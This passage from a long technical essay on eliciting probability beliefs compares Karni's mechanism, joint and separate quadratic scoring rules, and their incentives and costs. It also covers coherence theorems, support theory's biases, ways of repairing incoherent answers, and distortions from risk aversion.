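The mechanism uses chance twice, in the random number and in the lottery ticket, and Kiefer (2016), in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles*, separates their effects. The random number is enough to make a risk-neutral respondent honest, even if the questioner replaces the lottery ticket with a sure payment equal to its average value. The lottery ticket extends the result to people who are not risk-neutral. Kiefer also reverses the question by fixing a probability and asking for a quantity, for example the loan default rate that an expert thinks is as likely to be too high as too low. Several such answers give points on a distribution. This approach suits a quantity on a continuous scale better than an election.

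Others proposed this before Karni. Schlag and colleagues credit Ducharme and Donnell in 1973, and list Grether, Allen and Holt among those who proposed variations. In *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, Healy (2020) names Grether's 1981 paper as the first use known to him, but adds that the idea "comes straight out of Savage (1954)". BDM stands for Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, who used a random price in 1964 to find out what people would pay for something. Karni's version replaces the price with a probability.

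### The same mechanism as a list of choices

Healy's 2020 note presents the mechanism as a hundred simple choices. In the first row, the respondent chooses between $20 if A wins and a 1 per cent chance of $20. In the second row, the alternative is a 2 per cent chance, and so on up to 100 per cent. The questioner then draws one row at random and gives the respondent what she chose in that row.

A respondent who believes that A has a 50 per cent chance prefers the bet on A in the first 49 rows and the lottery in the last 50, and has no preference in row 50. Since anyone with a definite belief switches only once, she can name the row where she would switch, and the questioner fills in her choices. The row the questioner draws serves as q. If she names the wrong row, she gets the option she likes less in some rows and gains nothing in the others.

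*Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compares two more versions from Karni's paper in a laboratory experiment. In the "declarative" version, the respondent states a number, as in the four steps above. In the "clock" version, a number rises from zero and she decides when to drop out. If she drops out before the number reaches q, she gets the lottery ticket; otherwise she gets the bet on A.

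When there are several candidates, Healy repeats the list for each one, draws one candidate at random, and then draws a row from that candidate's list. Healy says that whether to require the probabilities to sum to one is "up to you". The respondent does best to be honest either way, but the choice can greatly change the cost, depending on how the questioner pays.

Healy observes that a questioner could also draw more often from the rows near where people are likely to switch, since a respondent is almost indifferent there and has little reason to take care. Suppose the questioner is sure that nobody gives any candidate more than a 50 per cent chance, and draws only from the first 50 rows. This doubles the chance that a given error matters, which raises the expected loss to that of the quadratic score. But a respondent who does believe 70 per cent then has no reason to say 70 instead of 60.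 Healy also thinks that unequal chances would be harder to explain.

### What the separate scores add up to

Consider an election with five candidates, A to E, and a respondent whose beliefs are (0.4, 0.3, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05). If the questioner scores each answer with the two-outcome quadratic score, the five scores add up to 5 minus the sum of the squared errors. That sum is the squared distance D from the joint rule. With n states, and x for the list of answers,

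total of the separate scores = n − D(x, i)

The joint score is 1 − D. It differs from the total of the separate scores only by a constant, so the two give the same incentive before the questioner converts them into money. The incentives differ after conversion because of the range of totals the questioner has to allow for.

If the answers sum to one, D is at most 2, so the total lies between n − 2 and n. With five candidates, even the worst coherent report scores 3 out of 5. A respondent who says A is certain to win when B wins scores 0 on the questions about A and B, but gets full marks for saying that the other three candidates would lose.

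Separate answers don't have to sum to one. A respondent who gives A no chance and calls each of the other four certain scores 0 on every question if A wins. The total can therefore fall anywhere from 0 to n. No sensible person would give such answers, but a questioner who has promised never to charge anyone must choose a scale on which even they earn at least zero. Under a payment cap M, the joint payment is M × (1 − D/2), while

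separate payment = M × (1 − D/n)

Under separate quadratic scores, a misreport therefore costs M/n times its squared distance from the respondent's beliefs. Under the joint rule it costs M/2 times that distance, so the joint rule's incentive is n/2 times as strong. Paying for only one question, drawn at random, leaves the incentive from separate scores unchanged, because each answer can then earn up to M but is paid with probability 1/n. Karni's mechanism halves that incentive, to M/(2n).

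De Haan (2020), in *Eliciting belief distributions using a random two-level partitioning of the state space*, uses the joint rule and Karni's mechanism as benchmarks for a new method for distributions with many bins. With payments scaled between 0 and 1, de Haan derives a loss of half the squared distance for the joint rule. Karni's mechanism is applied with a separate random number for each bin and a prize of 1/n per bin, so that the total cannot exceed 1. The loss is then the same M/(2n).

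With five candidates and a $10 cap, the three procedures compare as follows. The third column shows how much the respondent loses by answering 20 per cent five times without thinking.

| Procedure | Expected loss from a misreport | Loss from answering 20% five times | Expected payment for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint quadratic rule | $5 × squared distance | 42.5 cents | $6.43 |
| Separate quadratic scores | $2 × squared distance | 17 cents | $8.57 |
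| Karni's mechanism for each candidate | $1 × squared distance | 8.5 cents | $5.29 |

Separate quadratic scores cost the questioner over $2 more on average than the joint rule and give respondents only two fifths as much incentive. Karni's mechanism is cheaper than either at this cap, but respondents lose less than 10 cents by not thinking at all.

### Paying for the same incentive

A questioner who wants separate scores to be as strong an incentive as the joint rule has to make each answer worth up to M/2. The total payment is then

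(M/2) × (n − D) = M × (1 − D/2) + (n − 2) × M/2

The first term on the right is the joint payment. The second is an extra amount that the questioner pays whichever state occurs and whatever the respondent says. With five candidates and M = $10, it comes to $15. An honest respondent receives $22.58 instead of $7.58 if A wins, and $19.08 instead of $4.08 if E wins. On average she receives $21.43 instead of $6.43.

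The extra $15 comes from the three questions on which even the worst coherent forecaster earns the full $5. It adds no incentive for honesty or effort, because the respondent would get it anyway. For a hundred respondents, the expected bill rises from about $640 to about $2,140. The flat amount also grows with the number of states, to $40 per person for ten states and $90 for twenty, while the joint payment never exceeds $10.

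Drawing one question for payment may look like a way to save, but the prize on that question would have to be $25 to provide the same incentive, so the average payment is still $21.43. Karni's mechanism needs a $10 prize for each candidate, or a single prize of $50 if the questioner draws one candidate at random:

| Procedure, with the same incentive | Most the questioner can owe | Expected payment for honesty | Extra cost |
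|---|---|---|---|
| Joint quadratic rule | $10 | $6.43 | – |
| Separate quadratic scores | $25 | $21.43 | $15 |
| Karni's mechanism for each candidate | $50 | $26.43 | $20 |

Karni's mechanism costs an extra (n − 1) × M/2 on average over the random draws. That is M/2 more than the extra cost of separate quadratic scores, because exactly one candidate wins and the respondent collects the bonus of half a prize for that candidate. Some economists think the mechanism is worth its price because it relies on weaker assumptions about how people treat risk. Holt (2026), in *Belief elicitation and learning*, argues for replacing the quadratic rule entirely with menus of choices.

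The questioner might try to save money by asking about only four of the five candidates and working out the fifth by subtraction. Under a $10 cap, each answer is then worth up to $2.50 instead of $2. Wrongly moving ten percentage points between two of the four costs the respondent 5 cents instead of 4, which is still half the 10 cents it costs under the joint rule. Moving ten points between one of the four and the fifth costs only 2.5 cents, because the respondent is scored on only one of the two errors. If the four answers add up to more than one, subtraction gives the fifth candidate a negative probability.

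*Optimization of Scoring Rules* finds a loss of similar size for a different incentive, the reward for gathering information. In the paper's main example, a student grades a classmate's work by forecasting whether it meets each of n criteria. Unlike the candidates, the criteria can all hold at once, so the forecasts need not sum to one. The paper compares the sum of separate scores with the best possible rule under the same cap, and proves that in the worst case the separate scores reward effort less by a factor proportional to n.

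Suppose there are 20 criteria, the work is as likely as not to meet each one, and reading it has an independent 1-in-20 chance of settling whether it meets each one. If the teacher pays 50 cents for each criterion the student calls correctly, reading the work raises the expected payment by only 25 cents. If the teacher lets the student pick one criterion and pays $10 for a correct call on it, reading raises the expected payment by $3.21, because there is a 64 per cent chance that it settles at least one. The second scheme gives students a strong reason to read but little reason to be careful about the criteria they don't pick, so a questioner who wants the whole distribution can't rely on it. The paper also leaves open whether a rule of this kind is close to the best when the states are exclusive, as they are in an election.

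### When the extra cost disappears

With two states, n − 2 is zero, so the joint rule has no advantage over separate quadratic scores. Karni's mechanism still costs M/2 more than the joint rule, because it wastes half of its money regardless of the number of states.

The cost also disappears if the questioner can charge respondents. She pays the separate scores and deducts the flat amount, which leaves the joint payment. Laboratories often pay people for turning up, and this money could cover the deduction. In one experiment in Healy's slides, each participant got $12 for turning up and could win another $8. With five states and a cap of $8, the flat amount would also be $12. The questioner would have to tell participants in advance that the $12 was at risk, and some might then stay away.

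A third way is to require the answers to sum to one. The questioner can ask about the candidates one at a time, have the respondent adjust her answers until they add up to one, and pay for all of them together. The total score can't fall below n − 2, so the questioner can safely deduct the flat amount, which makes this method equivalent to the joint rule. The requirement saves no money if the questioner draws one question for payment. Answers that sum to one can still score 0 on that question, as when the respondent was certain of A, B won, and the draw picks A. The prize for that one answer still has to lie between 0 and M, so the incentive remains M/n. Skipping the requirement, which Healy calls optional, therefore does no harm if the questioner also follows Healy's advice to pay for one bin at random.

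Azar and Micali (2012), in *The Query Complexity of Scoring Rules*, run into a similar loss with a joint report. They wanted a rule that remains practical when the states are too numerous to add up their squares. In their rule, the expert describes the whole distribution, the questioner draws one state at random, and the payment is

1 + (2/n) × (probability given to the state that occurred) − (probability given to the state drawn)²

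The questioner looks up only two numbers, and the payment is never negative. Its average over the draw is a constant plus 1/n of the quadratic score 2rᵢ − (r₁² + … + rₙ²). The payment can be as high as 1 + 2/n, so under a cap M a misreport lowers the expected payment by M/(n + 2) times its squared distance from the respondent's true beliefs. With five states and a $10 cap, that is $1.43 times the squared distance, so the random draw saves the questioner arithmetic but gives an even weaker incentive than separate quadratic scores. Kiefer describes a similar device for numerical quantities, in which the questioner draws an interval at random and scores the probability that the reported distribution gives to it.

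Azar and Micali warn that an expert might gain from announcing numbers that don't sum to one, such as twice every probability. Their own rule prevents this because, as with the quadratic score, honest answers earn the most on average even when the numbers need not sum to one. Doubling every probability would earn the expert no more on average than reporting zero for every outcome.

The same fact gives the questioner a way to let answers add up to any number without paying the flat amount. She scores all the answers together, deducts the flat amount from the total, and rounds the result up to zero if it is negative. Under this rule, unlike the one with the factor m/(m − 1), only incoherent answers can produce a negative result before rounding. For example, a respondent who gives A and B a probability of 1 each and the others 0 would owe $5 if C won, but rounding reduces that to zero. For every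 incoherent list, there is a coherent list that earns more before rounding, whichever state occurs, and coherent lists never earn less than zero. Rounding therefore can't put the incoherent list ahead, and honesty still has the highest expected payment. The questioner keeps the $10 cap and the joint rule's full incentive, except against answers so incoherent that the rounding applies. However, she can't draw a single question for payment, because she no longer scores each answer on its own.

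## When separate answers do not add up

Rounding negative payments up to zero is safe because for every incoherent list of answers there is a coherent list that scores better whichever state occurs. Predd, Osherson and colleagues trace this theorem to de Finetti's 1974 work in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007). The theorem gives a respondent a reason to make her answers add up, whatever she thinks about the election.

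Suppose she answers 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.3 for C, which makes 1.2. Taking a third of the excess, about 0.067, off each answer gives a coherent list with a smaller squared distance from every possible outcome:

| Answers (A, B, C) | Squared distance if A wins | If B wins | If C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.900 |
| (0.433, 0.333, 0.233) | 0.487 | 0.687 | 0.887 |

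The gain is 0.0133 in each case. To see why it doesn't depend on the winner, let T be the total of the original answers x, and let t = (T − 1)/n be the amount taken off each to get the coherent list y. The squared distance is the sum of the squared answers, minus twice the answer for the winner, plus 1. Going back from y to x raises the sum of squares by 2t + nt², because the entries of y sum to one. It also raises the winner's answer by t, which takes 2t off the squared distance again. What remains is

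D(x, i) − D(y, i) = nt² = (T − 1)²/n

The same formula holds when the answers sum to less than one and the respondent has to raise them.

### The proof by projection

Subtracting the same amount from every answer can make a small one negative. The answers (0.9, 0.6, 0) sum to 1.5, and subtracting 1/6 from each to bring the sum to 1 would give C a probability of −1/6. A proof that covers such cases needs a little geometry.

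With three states, each list of answers is a point in space. The coherent lists form a flat triangle whose corners are the three possible outcomes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). An incoherent list x lies off the triangle. Let y be the point of the triangle nearest to x, known as the projection of x. Now draw one line from y to x and another from y to any corner. The angle between them cannot be less than 90 degrees, because then a short step from y towards the corner would lead to a point of the triangle even nearer to x. When the angle at y is 90 degrees or more, Pythagoras's theorem gives an inequality:

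squared distance from x to the corner ≥ squared distance from x to y + squared distance from y to the corner

So whichever outcome occurs, moving from x to y reduces the squared distance to the outcome by at least the squared distance between x and y. For (0.9, 0.6, 0), the nearest coherent list is (0.65, 0.35, 0). By switching to it, the respondent gains 0.125 if A or B wins and 0.625 if C wins. The same argument holds for any number of states.

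No list of probabilities can score better than a coherent list in every state, because a respondent whose beliefs matched the coherent list would expect it to score better than any other.

Predd and colleagues proved the theorem for every continuous strictly proper rule that scores each answer separately and adds up the scores. They replaced the squared distance with the expected loss under the rule and showed that this loss obeys the same inequality. Pettigrew's *Accuracy-first epistemology without additivity* (2021) extended the theorem to continuous strictly proper rules that don't add up separate scores. Its proof had a flaw, which others have since repaired. Pruss's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) replaced continuity with a weaker condition and proved that the condition is optimal.

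### How much the sure loss is worth

De Finetti's earlier betting argument leads to the same standard of coherence. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) explains that in this argument, a person's probabilities are the prices she considers fair for bets. In *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane give conditions under which the betting and scoring arguments still agree when another strictly proper rule replaces the quadratic one.

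The same answers count as incoherent under betting and under scoring, but the penalties are very different. Suppose the respondent with answers (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) will pay those prices for tickets that each pay $1 if the named candidate wins. An opponent can sell her one ticket on each candidate for a total of $1.20 and pay back $1 after the election. With $10 tickets she loses $2. Under separate quadratic scores with a $10 cap, the same answers cost her a sure 4.4 cents, which is too little to make anyone correct their answers. The betting loss is proportional to the excess over 1, and the opponent chooses the stakes. The scoring loss is proportional to the square of the excess divided by the number of states, and the cap limits the stakes.

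When prediction markets trade each outcome separately, traders can profit from inconsistent prices. On Polymarket, a ticket on one of several exclusive outcomes pays $1 if that outcome occurs, so the prices of a full set should add up to $1. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo and colleagues (2025) found many occasions when they did not, and estimated that traders had made about $40 million by exploiting these and similar inconsistencies between related markets. Such trades make the prices more consistent, but nobody corrects the answers on a questionnaire this way.

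### Does the theorem show that beliefs should be probabilities?

Some philosophers use the theorem to argue that incoherent beliefs are irrational. They reason that beliefs should be accurate, and that for every incoherent set of beliefs, some coherent set is more accurate whatever happens. Norton objects that the conclusion is built into the choice of scoring rule.

If the penalty is the cube of each error instead of the square, answering one third for each of the three candidates gives a total penalty of 0.370, whoever wins. Answering 0.414 for each gives only 0.343, although those answers sum to 1.24. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* points out that if the penalty is the absolute size of each error, three answers of zero have a total penalty of 1, against 4/3 for three answers of one third. Norton shows that with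 more than two states, the square is the only power for which the undominated answers sum to one. With 28 states and the fourth power, for example, the best equal answers are a quarter each, which add up to 7.

Norton stresses that changing the exponent from 2 to 2.01 or 1.99 is enough to break the result. The effect is small, though. With three candidates, the best equal answers then sum to about 1.005 or 0.995. The more serious point is that the idea of accuracy alone doesn't determine how to weigh a high probability for the winner against high probabilities for the losers. Strictly proper rules weigh these in a way that favours coherent answers, but their designers intended this.

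Defenders have therefore looked for independent reasons to use such rules. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, the philosopher James Joyce argued that any coherent set of probabilities could be the true chances of something, such as the faces of a loaded die. A person who learned those chances ought to adopt them, so under a good measure of accuracy, no other set should be at least as accurate in every state and more accurate in some. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections. Alan Hájek doubts that every coherent set could be a set of chances, since some of the propositions may themselves be about chances. The other objection is that a parallel argument would protect incoherent beliefs too, since we can imagine someone learning from a mischievous god that a certain incoherent set is the only rational response to her evidence.

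Williams and Pettigrew offer a simpler test. If a person has to give the same number to every proposition on a list, the most accurate number should be the proportion of the propositions that are true. For three candidates, of whom exactly one wins, that is one third. The third-power penalty fails because it is smallest at 0.414, and the plain error fails because it is smallest at zero. If the penalty is continuous and the total is the sum of the penalties on each proposition, only strictly proper rules pass. This is the most persuasive of the replies, although a sceptic can answer that proportions of a whole already sum to one, so the test assumes much of what it is meant to support.

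Campbell-Moore and Levinstein show in *Strict Propriety is Weak* that strict properness follows from ordinary properness if scores are additive and an answer closer to the truth always scores better. Under those conditions, defenders of strict properness only need to argue for ordinary properness.

Pruss, in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, takes Norton's objection further by describing an opponent who can make sensible decisions with incoherent beliefs. To value a bet, she starts with its lowest possible payoff and adds each step up to the next payoff, weighted by her belief that she will get at least that much. As long as she never gives an event a higher number than a broader event that includes it, she never prefers a bet that pays less in every state. She can agree that coherent people should expect their own beliefs to be the most accurate, but she will want the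 same for her incoherent beliefs. No scoring rule can meet this demand and also make every incoherent set of beliefs score worse than some coherent set in every state. Pruss concludes that the accuracy arguments lend only modest support to the view that beliefs must be probabilities.

None of this undermines the quadratic rule as a way of paying respondents. Norton calls that use "benign" because it assumes that the respondent already has probabilities to report. Pettigrew notes that adding up the scores is natural when the losses are in something whose value to the person is proportional to its amount, as money is for a risk-neutral respondent.

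The assumption that respondents have coherent beliefs does matter, however, to the choice between formats, because the two formats elicit the same numbers only from people whose probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the respondent really believes the numbers 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Norton shows that if she uses them as weights in the joint rule, her best report is those numbers divided by their total, (0.417, 0.333, 0.25), and describes this as rewarding her for lying. With separate questions, she weighs each candidate's chance of winning against that candidate's chance of losing. If she thinks B has a 40 per cent chance of winning and a 60 per cent chance of losing, her best answer about B is 0.4.

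### Why separate answers tend to add up to too much

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a patient to 52 physicians and asked each for the probability of one of four outcomes, exactly one of which had to occur. The average answers were 14 per cent for dying during the hospital stay, 26 per cent for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55 per cent for living between one and ten years, and 69 per cent for living more than ten years. No physician was inconsistent, since each gave only one answer, but the group's averages add up to 164 per cent instead of 100.

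Tversky and Koehler (1994) had proposed an explanation in *Support Theory*. In their account, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind, and the judged probability of A is

support for A ÷ (support for A + support for the alternative)

When the alternative is "someone other than A", people don't think of all the ways it could come true, so they give it less support than they would give B and C if the question named them. For example, suppose the candidates have support of 5, 3 and 2, and lumping two of them together reduces their combined support by a fifth. A respondent asked about A compares 5 with 4 instead of 5 with 5, and answers 56 per cent instead of 50. Likewise, she answers 35 per cent for B and 24 for C, which brings the total to about 114 per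 cent. With only two candidates there is nothing to lump together, so the theory predicts that the answers will sum to 100 per cent.

In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, Stanford students gave an average probability of 58 per cent that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes. The average answers to separate questions about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73 per cent.

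The excess grows with the number of alternatives. Fox and Tversky (1998), in *A Belief-Based Account of Decision Under Uncertainty*, asked basketball fans for the chance that each of the eight teams left in the professional playoffs would win. The answers added up to about 2.4 for the eight teams, about 1.4 for the four divisions, and about 1 for the two conferences. Under separate quadratic scores with a $10 cap, a fan whose eight answers sum to 2.4 could be sure of earning at least 31 cents more by giving a coherent list. That is still a small amount for such a large inconsistency.

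Totals can also fall below one. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz found this for very obscure questions (*A Note on Superadditive Probability Judgment*, 1999). On such questions, people can think of little evidence for the answer they are judging, and they neglect the fact that the alternative has just as little.

### Why a displayed list has a bias of its own

A joint question removes this error by making the answers add up, but it also makes them depend on how the questioner draws up the list. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people to divide the cases in which a car fails to start among the possible causes. One group saw six named causes, such as the battery and the ignition, and "all other problems", to which they gave 7.8 per cent of cases. Another group saw a list without the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. The first group had given those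 three causes 39 per cent between them, so "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8 per cent, but it rose only to 14.0. The second group gave most of the omitted causes' share to the causes still on the list.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, call this effect partition dependence. They suggest that people begin by giving every item on the list an equal probability and adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, Fox and Clemen found the effect for both separate events and ranges of a number. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it.

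A respondent believes that candidates A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but her reports go only three quarters of the way from equal shares to those beliefs. When the list shows all three candidates, she reports about 0.458, 0.308 and 0.233. When it shows only "A" and "another candidate", equal shares are 0.5 each, so she reports 0.5 for A. Her answer for A changes by about four points even though her beliefs stay the same. Under the joint rule with a $10 cap, the distorted three-way report lowers her expected payment by only 1.5 cents, so she has little financial reason to correct it.

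The questioner can detect bias in separate answers by checking whether they sum to one. A joint answer always sums to one, however she splits the list of outcomes, so its total can't reveal bias. To detect it, she would have to give different lists to different groups and compare the results.

### Three ways to repair the answers

If the answers do not add up to 1, the questioner can divide each by the total, replace the list with its projection (the nearest probability distribution), or ask the respondent to revise it. Dividing keeps the ratios between the answers, while projecting keeps the differences between them, except that any answer that would become negative is set to zero.

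Often the choice hardly matters. In the example with support of 5, 3 and 2, both calculations bring every answer to within 1.5 percentage points of the proportions the full list would give. With a large excess and one small answer, they can differ a great deal, as the physicians' averages show:

| Outcome | Average answer | Divided by the total | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies during the hospital stay | 14% | 8.5% | 0% |
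| Leaves hospital, dies within a year | 26% | 15.9% | 9.3% |
| Lives one to ten years | 55% | 33.5% | 38.3% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% | 42.1% | 52.3% |

The projection puts the patient's probability of dying in hospital at zero, which no physician would accept when the average answer was 14 per cent. Dividing the answers by their total gives a more believable result.

Projecting incoherent answers onto the triangle improves the quadratic score in every state. It also brings the answers closer to the respondent's true beliefs, provided those beliefs are coherent, because the inequality used in the proof holds for every point of the triangle as well as for its corners. Dividing the answers by their sum guarantees neither improvement. For example, dividing (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) by 1.2 improves the score if B or C wins, but if A wins the squared distance rises from 0.500 to 0.514, because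 A's answer falls by more than an equal share of the excess.

Dividing the answers by their total, T, has the corresponding guarantee under another rule. Pettigrew lists a version of the logarithmic rule in which the penalty is the usual −ln of the answer for the state that occurs, plus the sum of all the answers. The added sum stops respondents from answering 100 per cent for every state. Under this rule, dividing by T lowers the penalty by T − 1 − ln T whichever state occurs, an amount that is positive whenever T is not 1. For a total of 1.2, the reduction is 0.018. So neither repair is best in general. Subtracting makes sense if the errors are about the same size for every answer, and dividing does if larger answers have proportionally larger errors. When some answers are small, dividing is the safer default because it never reduces a positive probability to zero.

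Sending the answers back lets the respondent use her own knowledge of which number she is least sure of, which neither calculation uses. She may realise that she gave C 30 per cent without thinking about A and B, and lower only that answer. But she now sees the whole list and its total, so she is answering a joint question and may be pulled towards equal shares. She may also take the whole excess off whichever answer is easiest to change. The original answers are worth keeping for comparison.

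### Paying on the repaired answers

The questioner could also announce that she will repair any incoherent list and then score it with the joint rule. The repaired list is always coherent, so she can offer the joint rule's full incentive under the same cap, without the flat amount that separate scores require.

Honest answers still maximize the respondent's expected payment, but other answers can now do equally well. A respondent who states beliefs of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is scored on exactly that list, because both repairs leave coherent answers unchanged, and no other scored list has a higher expected payment. But the answers (1, 0.6, 0.4) earn the same if the questioner divides by the total, and (0.6, 0.4, 0.3) earn the same if she projects, because the repair turns them into (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The payment is therefore strictly proper among coherent lists but only proper among all lists. Every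 best answer leads to the same repaired list, so the questioner still learns the respondent's beliefs, but she can no longer learn anything reliable from the total of the original answers.

Dividing has a further advantage for respondents whose beliefs are themselves incoherent. By Norton's calculation, someone who believes (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) does best under the joint rule when the questioner scores those numbers divided by their total. If the questioner does the division, the respondent can report what she believes. With projection, the questioner would score (0.433, 0.333, 0.233) instead of (0.417, 0.333, 0.25), and the respondent would have a small reason to adjust her answers. Division doesn't work for a list of zeros, because the total is zero, but the questioner could treat that list as equal shares.

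A questioner who wants to use the total as evidence of how consistently people think should pay on the answers as given and adjust them to sum to one only in her own analysis. Each answer then affects the payment directly, and a coherent respondent has only one best list of answers.

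## Risk aversion, hedging and which answers to pay for

The proof that honesty pays best compares average payments, but a respondent who dislikes risk does not choose by the average. Economists describe her with a utility function u, where u(x) is the value to her of x dollars and each extra dollar adds less than the one before. She picks the answer with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these values weighted by her beliefs. For example, if u is the square root, a 50 per cent chance of $10 is worth the same to her as a sure $2.50.

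Suppose there are two states, the payment cap is $10, and she believes that A will win with probability 0.8. An honest report pays $9.60 if A wins and $3.60 if A loses. With square-root utility, an extra dollar is worth 63 per cent more to her when she has $3.60 than when she has $9.60. If she lowers her report slightly, she moves money from the good case to the bad one and gives up almost nothing on average. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, give the condition that determines where she stops. With u′ for the value of an extra dollar and q for her report, it is

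0.8 × (1 − q) × u′(payment if A wins) = 0.2 × q × u′(payment if A loses)

For a risk-neutral person the two u′ terms cancel, so q = 0.8. A person with square-root utility reports about 0.74 instead, and gets $9.31 if A wins and $4.57 if A loses. Her average payment is 4 cents lower than if she had honestly reported 0.8, but the gamble is worth a sure $8.23 to her, compared with $8.17 for the honest report.

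With two states, risk aversion pulls reports towards 50 per cent under all the usual proper scoring rules, except when the belief is exactly 0, 50 or 100 per cent. The pull is stronger for more risk-averse people.

Savage hoped that small payments would solve the problem. They would if people counted the payment as part of their savings. Someone with square-root utility and $1,000 in the bank would report 79.95 per cent instead of 80. But *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, 2012) cites experiments in which people are clearly risk-averse even over small gambles. If the respondent applies the square root to the payment alone, cutting the cap from $10 to $1 doesn't change the report, because both possible payments shrink in the same proportion. Under other utility functions, smaller payments can reduce the distortion or increase it.

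Armantier and Treich tested this in Ouagadougou in 2009 with 301 current and former university students. Each participant estimated the probabilities of 30 events about a roll of two ten-sided dice. The true probabilities ranged from 3 to 90 per cent, and most participants were paid by a quadratic rule, with a basic top payment of 4,000 CFA francs (nearly $9). They overestimated probabilities below about 50 per cent and underestimated those above it. When Armantier and Treich multiplied the payments by ten, which put the top prize above a new graduate's monthly salary, the reports moved closer to 50 per cent. Reports were less biased but noisier when the payments were hypothetical. Risk aversion cannot be the whole explanation, because the bias was also larger for events whose probabilities were harder to work out, such as the two dice adding up to between 2 and 6.

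### Three or more states

Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller derive the best report for any number of states:

rᵢ = pᵢ × u′(payment in state i) ÷ (average of u′ over all states, weighted by beliefs)

The respondent therefore overstates the probabilities of states in which an extra dollar would be worth more to her than average. With square-root utility and beliefs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), her best report under the joint rule is about (0.465, 0.311, 0.224). She then receives $7.83 if A wins, instead of the $8.10 she would get by reporting her true beliefs, and $5.42 instead of $5.10 if C wins.

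In this example every answer moves towards one third, but that doesn't always happen. If she believes (0.6, 0.35, 0.05), her best report is about (0.56, 0.37, 0.07), so her answer for B moves further above one third. An honest report would pay $8.58 if A won but only $6.08 if B won, so she wants more money if B wins, as well as in the unlikely case that C wins. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that if she thinks one state is more likely than another, her report keeps them in that order but brings their ratio closer to 1. Here the ratio of A to C falls from 12 to less than 8.

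They also show that taking such reports at face value can lead a firm to rank a better project below a worse one. Suppose a project may fail and earn nothing, earn $100,000, or earn $10 million. A forecaster with square-root utility who gives failure and the big success 50 per cent each will report honestly, because the scoring rule then pays her the same in either case. She then hears news that moves five percentage points from failure to the small success. This makes the project worth more. But an honest report would now pay her much less if the small success occurred, so she insures herself by reporting about (0.446, 0.071, 0.483). The firm's estimate of the project's value falls from $5 million to about $4.84 million. This cannot happen with only two states, because a higher belief always leads to a higher report.

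The distortion is much smaller when beliefs are spread over many states, because no state then pays much more than the others. Suppose a respondent divides her beliefs about a number among ten ranges, with probabilities rising from 2 per cent at each end to 18 per cent for each of the two in the middle. If she has square-root utility, she reports 17.4 per cent instead of 18, and 2.2 instead of 2. The size of the distortion depends on how spread out her beliefs are, not on the number of ranges. If she puts 80 per cent on one range and 20 on another, she reports 74 and 26 however many ranges the questioner adds that she thinks have no chance.

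In *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries*, Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2014) tested the prediction that risk aversion hardly matters for whole distributions. They showed 126 students a spinning cage of red and white balls and had them spread 100 tokens over ten ranges for the percentage of red balls. Half were paid up to $50, and the others earned a chance of winning a fixed prize, which should remove any effect of risk aversion. The two groups' average percentages differed by 2.07 points, which was not statistically significant. The result fits the theory but is a weak test of it, because flattening a symmetric distribution leaves its average unchanged.

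### The same beliefs under different payments

If the questioner pays every separate quadratic score, the total is the joint payment plus a flat sum, apart from a change of scale. The respondent faces the same gamble with some extra money, so she hedges in the same way. The formula for her best report still holds, so her answers add up to one even though nothing requires them to. The flat sum makes her a little less averse to the risk if, as with square-root utility, people mind a given risk less when they are richer. But the questioner could get the same effect without separate questions by adding a fixed fee to the joint payment.

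Paying for one answer drawn at random creates a different gamble. A loss on the question about A can no longer offset a gain on the question about B, because only one of them counts. She therefore treats each question as if it were the only one, and moves each answer towards 50 per cent instead of towards the other answers. With square-root utility and beliefs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the best answers are:

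| Payment | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint quadratic payment | 0.465 | 0.311 | 0.224 | 1.00 |
| All separate quadratic scores | 0.478 | 0.308 | 0.214 | 1.00 |
| One separate quadratic score, drawn at random | 0.500 | 0.347 | 0.263 | 1.11 |

This respondent's beliefs are coherent, even though her total of 1.11 looks like the inconsistency that support theory predicts. With ten equally likely candidates, she would say about 17 per cent for each, for a total of about 166 per cent. Under the joint rule she would say 10 per cent for each, which is what she believes. A questioner who pays money for one quadratic score chosen at random therefore can't use the total as a reliable measure of how consistently people think.

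### When paying for all answers, or for one, is truthful

Healy, Azrieli and Chambers, in *Incentives in Experiments*, worked out which assumptions justify each way of paying. They call an answer truthful if the respondent would give the same answer when asked only that question. If the questioner assumes nothing about how people value combinations of prizes, only an experiment with a single question guarantees truthful answers.

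Paying for every answer makes it best to answer truthfully if a person's favourite combination of prizes always consists of her favourite from each question. A summary from Ohio State University explains how this can fail. Someone may prefer fruit to a single shoe, but choose the shoes if one question offers a left shoe and the next a right shoe. Someone who dislikes risk may choose a risky stock over a safe bond every time, because a collection of stocks is less risky than any one of them. Bets on the same election are an extreme case, because holding tickets on all the candidates guarantees a prize.

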